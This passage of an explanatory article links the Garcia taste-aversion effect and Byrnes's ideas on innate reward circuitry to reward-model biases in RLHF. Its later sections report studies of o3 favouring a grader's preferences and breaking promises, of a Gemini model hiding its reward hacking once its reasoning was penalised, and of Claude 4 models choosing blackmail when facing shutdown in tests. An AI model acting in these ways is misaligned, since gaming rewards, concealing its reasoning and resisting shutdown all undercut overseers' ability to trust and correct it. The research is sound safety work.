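Byrnes's basic rule works only if the right thought is active when the signal arrives. If someone were punched while thinking about last night's television, and their pain predictor updated instantly, thoughts of the programme would start to trigger an expectation of pain. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly avoids this because attention switches to the punch before the update happens.

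Byrnes has to amend his rule for taste aversion, because the taste is long gone when the nausea starts. He cites a 2015 paper on the insular cortex, in which Adaikkan and Rosenblum describe molecular mechanisms that put taste neurons into a special state for several hours after they fire. In the amended rule, credit goes to whichever neurons are in this state when the nausea arrives. This replaces the current activity $x_i$ in the equation above with a lingering record of recent activity, which machine learning researchers would call an eligibility trace.

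In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about what happens when the illness arrives. They gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and, 30 minutes later, an injection of lithium chloride. The drink was new to some of the mice, while others had drunk it safely on four earlier days. In a test two days later, the mice that had been new to the drink strongly avoided it, while the others still preferred it to water.

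The team also recorded individual neurons in the central amygdala, which receives illness signals from hindbrain cells called CGRP neurons. The new flavour activated 34% of the recorded amygdala neurons, compared with 11% for water and, in a separate experiment, 17% for a familiar flavour. Almost all of them became less active once the mice stopped drinking, so sustained firing could not have linked the flavour to the later illness.

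Half an hour later, the researchers used light to switch on the CGRP neurons. The amygdala neurons that had responded to the new flavour fired again, while the others changed little. Lithium had the same effect, unless the researchers had destroyed the CGRP neurons. The flavour neurons that the illness signal reactivated most strongly also responded more strongly when the mice next tasted the flavour. In other mice, switching on the CGRP neurons after a drink created an aversion without lithium.

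The same illness signal activated the amygdala more after a new flavour than after a familiar one, so the response depended on what the mouse had drunk and not only on fixed wiring. This supports the general idea of a flag and fits the suggestion that illness triggers a search of memory for recent tastes.

It is less clear what the flag consists of. Zimmerman and colleagues found that new flavours, unlike familiar ones, sharply raised the activity of the enzyme protein kinase A in the amygdala. The rise lasted only tens of seconds, but they presume its later effects on the neurons last much longer. Their candidate for the flag is also in a different part of the brain from Byrnes's, and they tested a delay of half an hour, not several hours. They also don't know how well the illness signal distinguishes the latest flavour from others.

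Byrnes's simple rule does not explain the result for mice that already knew the drink. A mouse that drinks Kool-Aid and stays well neither expects nausea nor feels any, so its prediction error is zero and no connection should change. It should later learn to avoid the drink as easily as a mouse that has never tasted it, but the mice that knew the drink learned less easily. The brain must also keep track of what is new, perhaps by giving new flavours a stronger flag.

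In *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues (2025) found that CGRP neurons respond to more than illness. One group became active within seconds when a mouse began to drink, and a different group responded to lithium. Only 4% responded to both. The first group reacted to sugar, fat, artificial sweetener and salty water, which suggests that it responds to swallowing more than to any particular taste.

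The researchers then silenced CGRP neurons only while mice drank a sweet solution, and let them work normally during the illness that followed. The mice drank as much as usual but did not develop an aversion. Jarvie and colleagues suggest that activity during drinking may tag neurons in the amygdala so that illness can reactivate them later. If so, swallowing would help determine which cues an animal can associate with illness, and a flash of light would not be one of them. That would explain Garcia's result, but neither team compared flavours with lights or sounds. The researchers also silenced CGRP neurons in general, so the experiment does not prove that the drinking-related group was responsible.

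One of Byrnes's claims about timing goes beyond the evidence. He writes that nausea creates an aversion to tastes from a few hours earlier, "not a few seconds earlier". But Garcia's rats learned about as well after short delays as after 30 minutes, which would be surprising if learning worked best after hours. Jarvie's control mice learned when the lithium injection followed a 30-minute drinking session, and the youngest rat pups learned only if the injection was immediate.

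These experiments do not quite test a gap of seconds, because lithium takes time to cause nausea. Switching on CGRP neurons moments after a single sip would be a better test. For now, the results are consistent with a flag that appears when an animal drinks and fades over hours, and they provide no evidence that animals fail to develop aversions to the most recent tastes.

### What can genes point to?

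Taste and nausea are easy cases for evolution because both begin with nerves in predictable locations, unlike many things people care about. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues that genes can wire circuits to sensory signals but not directly to learned concepts. For example, genes could connect a simple detector for cute faces to the nerves from the eye, but they could not build a circuit that responds whenever someone thinks about death, because each brain learns that concept for itself and stores it in a slightly different place.

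Turner thinks genes probably can't locate a concept by specifying roughly where it will end up, even if brains organise themselves in similar ways. He points out that the brains of people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would probably miss it in them, yet Turner doubts that blind people lack whatever makes others care about people. He puts the chance that genes can directly detect several interesting kinds of thought at about 3%. If he is right, most human values must come from fairly simple innate circuitry interacting with experience.

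Byrnes agrees that genes could hardly have reserved particular neurons for the concept of death, noting that some young children have no such concept at all. But he leaves room for indirect routes that work through learning.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks such arguments give evolution too small a role. He cites the Garcia effect as one of many evolved predispositions that shape learning, along with built-in expectations about how the world works and specialised ways of reasoning about kinship. He has also criticised shard theory, an account of human values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope, for assuming that the cortex starts out locally random. Miller points to evidence that genes influence structure throughout the brain and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age.

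Byrnes replied that he finds the genetic evidence compelling and that learning from scratch does not mean a blank slate. He thinks genes set most or all of the cortex's large-scale wiring, which biases each region towards learning certain kinds of patterns. An artificial neural network can likewise have an elaborate fixed layout but start with random connection strengths.

Byrnes is also not surprised that heritability rises with age. If people inherit different reward functions, they may need years to find the ideas and ways of living that suit them. He guesses that the brain's innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code to describe, while an adult's learned desires would take millions or billions.

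The Garcia effect does not settle this dispute, because both sides can explain it. Connecting a taste region to a predictor of nausea doesn't require specifying which neurons will represent sauce béarnaise. Kinship is a better test, because a relative has no single distinctive taste or appearance. Miller's view implies that evolution supplied some of the concepts people use to think about relatives, while on Byrnes's view people must learn those concepts with the help of simpler signals.

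Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, has proposed how simpler signals might do this. In what he calls proxy matching, a crude innate detector trains a more sophisticated learned one, which then replaces it. His example is imprinting, in which a chick's attraction to large moving objects keeps it near its mother until it has learned to recognise her. This can fail if the chick sees a person or a glider at the wrong moment and becomes attached to that instead.

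Asterisk describes a computer model that shows how several such steps could build on each other. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed that infants start with a simple cue for one object making another move. This cue picks out hands, because hands often move things. An infant that can recognise hands and faces can then work out where people are looking, because people tend to look at hands. The infant ends up with a fairly abstract idea, the direction of someone's gaze, without genes having to specify it.

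Turner replies that imprinting relies on things a chick can directly see, so it isn't an example of genes reaching an inaccessible concept. He also could not think of a proxy that would reliably pick out something like being cheated. Cannell suggests proxies for jealousy and empathy, such as innate sensitivity to smiles, tone of voice and other outward signs of emotion, but these are much more speculative than the chick example.

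Another objection to Turner is that animals had circuits for regulating hunger, danger and other internal states long before they had a cortex, and a learning brain that predicts those states will automatically tie its concepts to them. For example, a concept becomes linked to nausea simply by helping to predict it. Turner accepted that he should have said more about this, but knew of no evidence that it gives genes meaningful access to abstract ideas.

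### From wiring to reward functions

Byrnes's more recent work focuses on the Steering Subsystem's signals. He now treats reward function design as a priority for AI safety, and complains that reinforcement learning textbooks have hundreds of pages on how to maximise a reward but only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he asks what general principle underlies human social instincts, since they seem to show that a reward function can produce an agent that is not ruthless.

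Part of Byrnes's answer is that rewards can depend on thoughts. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on visible actions or the state of the world. Under such a reward, a system meant to lose reward for stealing loses it only when it gets caught. Human social rewards seem to work differently, because people can feel ashamed of something that nobody else will ever discover.

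This gives Thought Assessors a larger role than in the taste example, where the nausea comes from the gut and the predictor learns to anticipate it. With shame or pride, the predictors' own outputs help determine the reward. Asterisk cites young songbirds as evidence that brains can generate rewards from internal comparisons, because the birds' dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches a remembered song.

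*Social drives 1* (2025) is part of Byrnes's attempt to work out which innate rewards produce human social behaviour. He proposes that people find it rewarding when someone else has good feelings about them. He thinks this one reward could lead people to learn to seek credit, follow norms and take pride in their character. He rejects the idea of an innate drive for status as such, because he considers status too abstract for genes to specify.

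Designers who gave an AGI a similar reward would face a version of the rat's problem with bright, noisy, tasty water. People usually approve when an AI is honest, but they also approve when it only seems honest. Byrnes expects seeming honest to be easier to learn, because it predicts how people will immediately react. He thinks it may be more promising to start from an innate dislike of confusion and build towards pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully. He admits that the plan is convoluted and that nobody would have thought of it without the human example.

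## Do language models trained on human feedback show a similar bias?

Developers already train language models on human approval. Their best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly as follows:

1. Developers pretrain a neural network to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and usually give it some example conversations to imitate.
2. The network writes several answers to the same question, and people choose the one they prefer.
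3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
4. They adjust the first network by trial and error so that its answers earn higher scores.

The choices in the second step come without reasons. Someone may prefer an answer because it is accurate, but it will also differ from the other answer in length, tone and layout. If the more accurate answer is always longer, a reward model can fit every choice by rewarding accuracy, length or any mixture of the two. Well before 2025, researchers had noticed that RLHF could make models long-winded and too ready to agree with the user.

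### Accuracy and length

A very simple reward model shows how this happens. It gives each answer the score $r = w_a a + w_\ell \ell$, where $a$ is the answer's accuracy, $\ell$ is its length, and the two weights are what the model learns. Suppose the preferred answer leads its rival by $d_a$ in accuracy and $d_\ell$ in length. The model's estimate of the probability that a person would make this choice is

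$$p = \sigma(w_a d_a + w_\ell d_\ell), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training reduces the loss $-\log p$, which is large when the model considers the person's actual choice unlikely. Each step of gradient descent, the standard method for reducing a loss, changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_a = \eta\,(1-p)\,d_a, \qquad \Delta w_\ell = \eta\,(1-p)\,d_\ell$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

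Suppose every preferred answer has 1 more unit of accuracy and 3 more units of length than the rejected answer. Both weights start at zero, so $p$ is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the accuracy weight to 0.05 and the length weight to 0.15. The factor $\eta(1-p)$ shrinks as the model improves, but it is the same for both weights, so they stay in the ratio 1:3. If the weights are $k$ and $3k$, the preferred answer scores higher by $k \times 1 + 3k \times 3 = 10k$. Length accounts for $9k$ of that, or 90%.

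This reward model agrees with every human choice in its training data. But if a wrong answer is 1 unit less accurate and 1 unit longer than a short right answer, it gains $3k$ for length and loses $k$ for accuracy, so it scores $3k - k = 2k$ higher than the right answer.

The result depends on the units used to measure length. If the developers had chosen units three times as large, the lead in length would have been 1, the weights would have grown equally, and the short right answer would have won. No one chooses units of measurement for the features in a large neural network, but some features change its internal activity more than others, which can have a similar effect.

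### What a crossed test would need

The reward model has a salience bias. Length gets more credit because it varies more, and this would happen with any kind of feedback. The weights would still grow in the ratio 1:3 if the developers doubled the learning rate or replaced the human judges with software that made the same choices. Garcia and Koelling's crossed design ruled out a salience bias as the explanation for their rats' behavior.

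A true counterpart of their experiment would need two features that always occur together and two kinds of feedback. For example, researchers could collect programming answers that are either correct and polite or wrong and rude. They would train one copy of a model on software test results and another on users' thumbs-up ratings, then test both on answers that are correct but rude or polite but wrong. The result would be crossed if the copy trained on test results favoured correctness and the copy trained on ratings favoured politeness.

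Ordinary RLHF is unlikely to make a model learn different things depending on the source of its reward. Illness and shock reach a rat's brain along different nerves, whereas a language model's reward is usually a single number. Suppose software tests scored the answers of one copy of a model and users scored the answers of another. If both gave the same answers the same scores, and the training were otherwise identical, the two copies would end up identical.

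A crossed bias could appear only if the kind of feedback affected the learner in some other way. Engineers could arrange this by building separate reward predictors with different inputs, like the wiring Byrnes suggests for nausea. It might also happen without being designed if the prompt revealed where the feedback would come from. For example, a model trained on many texts about software tests and customer reviews might already associate tests with correctness and reviews with good manners.

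None of the studies described below crosses two features with two kinds of feedback, so the comparison between RLHF and the Garcia effect is an analogy. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes the closest experiment, which was based partly on models of animal conditioning. Brown and Young used reinforcement learning to train agents, each a small neural network, to reach an object such as a red cross. The object's colour and shape always came together, so both predicted the reward equally well. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, such as a red ring and a blue cross, and recorded which one it reached first.

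Shape generally carried over more strongly than colour, as earlier work on this type of image-processing network would suggest. When Brown and Young retrained agents on a second object that shared a feature with the first, the agents came to value its new feature much less than they otherwise would have. This resembles Byrnes's "Finders Keepers" rule, because the feature that already predicted the reward kept most of the credit. But all the agents received the same kind of reward, so the preference for shape is another salience bias.

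### What training signals reinforce

Several studies from 2026 examine what language models learn from ambiguous signals. Most concern reinforcement learning with automated grading rather than human feedback, but the signals are ambiguous in much the same way.

A language model can learn an unintended habit even when that habit sometimes leads to answers that aren't rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint about which answer another person had suggested. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. When later tested on wrong hints, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every one.

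When the hints were right half the time, following them would have earned nothing on the other half of the questions, so following hints and doing arithmetic did earn different rewards. But following such hints is still much better than guessing among four options, and copying a hint is probably easier for a small model than working out (36 + 22) × 6.

Soubki and colleagues describe the spread of such habits with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection. For any trait that an observer can judge from the answer alone, it reduces to

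$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is how strongly an answer shows the trait, $T$ is the average of $s$ over the model's answers, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers follow the hint, and one step makes each of those 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely. The covariance of $s$ and $\omega$ is 0.05, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 55%.

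The equation holds for any trait, so it can't explain why hint-following answers earned more reward. It does show that a trait only needs to accompany success to spread, and that this kind of training can't amplify a trait that appears in none of the model's answers. What the model learned earlier therefore has a large influence on the result. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

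Every rewarded answer also has the grader's approval, so as long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to help users. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents about what different parties wanted.

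Some copies learned that the automated grader favored one coding style and users favored the opposite, while others learned the reverse. A model that served users should have followed the users' preference in both cases. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less from version to version.

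Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents always described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
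|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would earn reward, so an honesty test under that belief would have made it look like the better model.

When Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, it usually identified the right one, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. A constant lean like this would not explain why the gap grew during o3's training. The finding may not apply to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

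One possible reason for such differences is how varied the training is. Pleasing the grader works on almost any task, whereas most other habits help with only a few. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes this strategy more likely to become dominant, even if it is rare at the start.

Penalties can be as ambiguous as rewards. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The concern was reward hacking, or earning reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable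 run without visible thoughts, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant.

The model avoided the penalty on incriminating thoughts mostly by writing less about its hacking rather than by hacking less. No built-in bias is needed to explain this, since the penalty acted directly on the words. The result is still a reason for caution about Byrnes's proposal that rewards should depend on thoughts, at least if designers plan to read those thoughts from text that the model can learn to change.

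*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure that involves RLHF more directly. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests where an AI agent faced being shut down. The great majority of the data meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless had been ordinary RLHF conversations, in which the model did not use software tools or act on its own. A model that behaved well only in chats would have received the same ratings on those conversations as one that behaved well in general.

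The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined temptations similar to those in the tests. This only cut the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. When the examples also discussed the AI's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI made the right choice in both sets of examples, so the added reasoning probably helped the model learn something more general than refusing one kind of offer.

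A different set of examples, in which the AI advised *users* about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well with a small fraction of the data. It also improved the model's results in a broader audit, which training on test-like cases had failed to do. Most of these experiments used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts with suitable rewards.

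### Is pretraining the counterpart of evolution?

Natural selection probably gave rats their bias, but a language model's biases have other sources. The maze agents' preference for shapes probably came from their network architecture. The 1:3 ratio in the reward model came from the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes in the weights, and from how the features were scaled. Other biases come from pretraining text. Some readers may find pretraining the most natural counterpart of evolution because it happens before any feedback.

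There is good evidence that this earlier training affects what models learn later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and alignment training, in which they trained models on synthetic documents about the principles the models were supposed to follow. Two models could then go through identical alignment training and end up with different values, depending on which documents had been used.

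Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining wherever its safety training has gaps. Claude may have learned some of its expectations about AI from science fiction, where AIs often behave badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A larger collection of stories and documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

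But selection acted directly on what Dunlap and Stephens's flies learned, while pretraining rewards a network for predicting text, regardless of how well it will later learn from human feedback. The resulting biases may be useful, irrelevant or harmful. If Claude did learn from fiction to expect AIs to misbehave, that expectation helped it predict stories but made it a worse assistant.

Pretraining is also a form of learning from experience. A model that connects customer reviews with politeness because it has read so many of them would resemble the experienced adult rats in Testa's argument rather than a one-day-old pup.

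The order of events also differs. Turner asked how genes could refer to concepts that each brain has yet to learn. RLHF starts with a network that has already learned concepts such as honesty and flattery, so feedback can strengthen them directly. But many of these concepts fit the same ratings, which makes it hard to strengthen only the intended one.

The way AI companies develop successive models is arguably closer to natural selection, because they keep the architectures, data mixtures and training methods that produced good models and drop the others. Unlike evolution, though, the companies can plan ahead, and they have gone through far fewer generations of models.

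Pretraining therefore biases later learning much as evolution does, but a model acquires those biases more like an adult rat that has learned from experience. Researchers could test this more easily in models than in animals, because developers can choose a model's training text. If a model showed a crossed bias, they could train another on text that reversed the usual links between kinds of feedback and kinds of merit, and see whether the bias reversed too.
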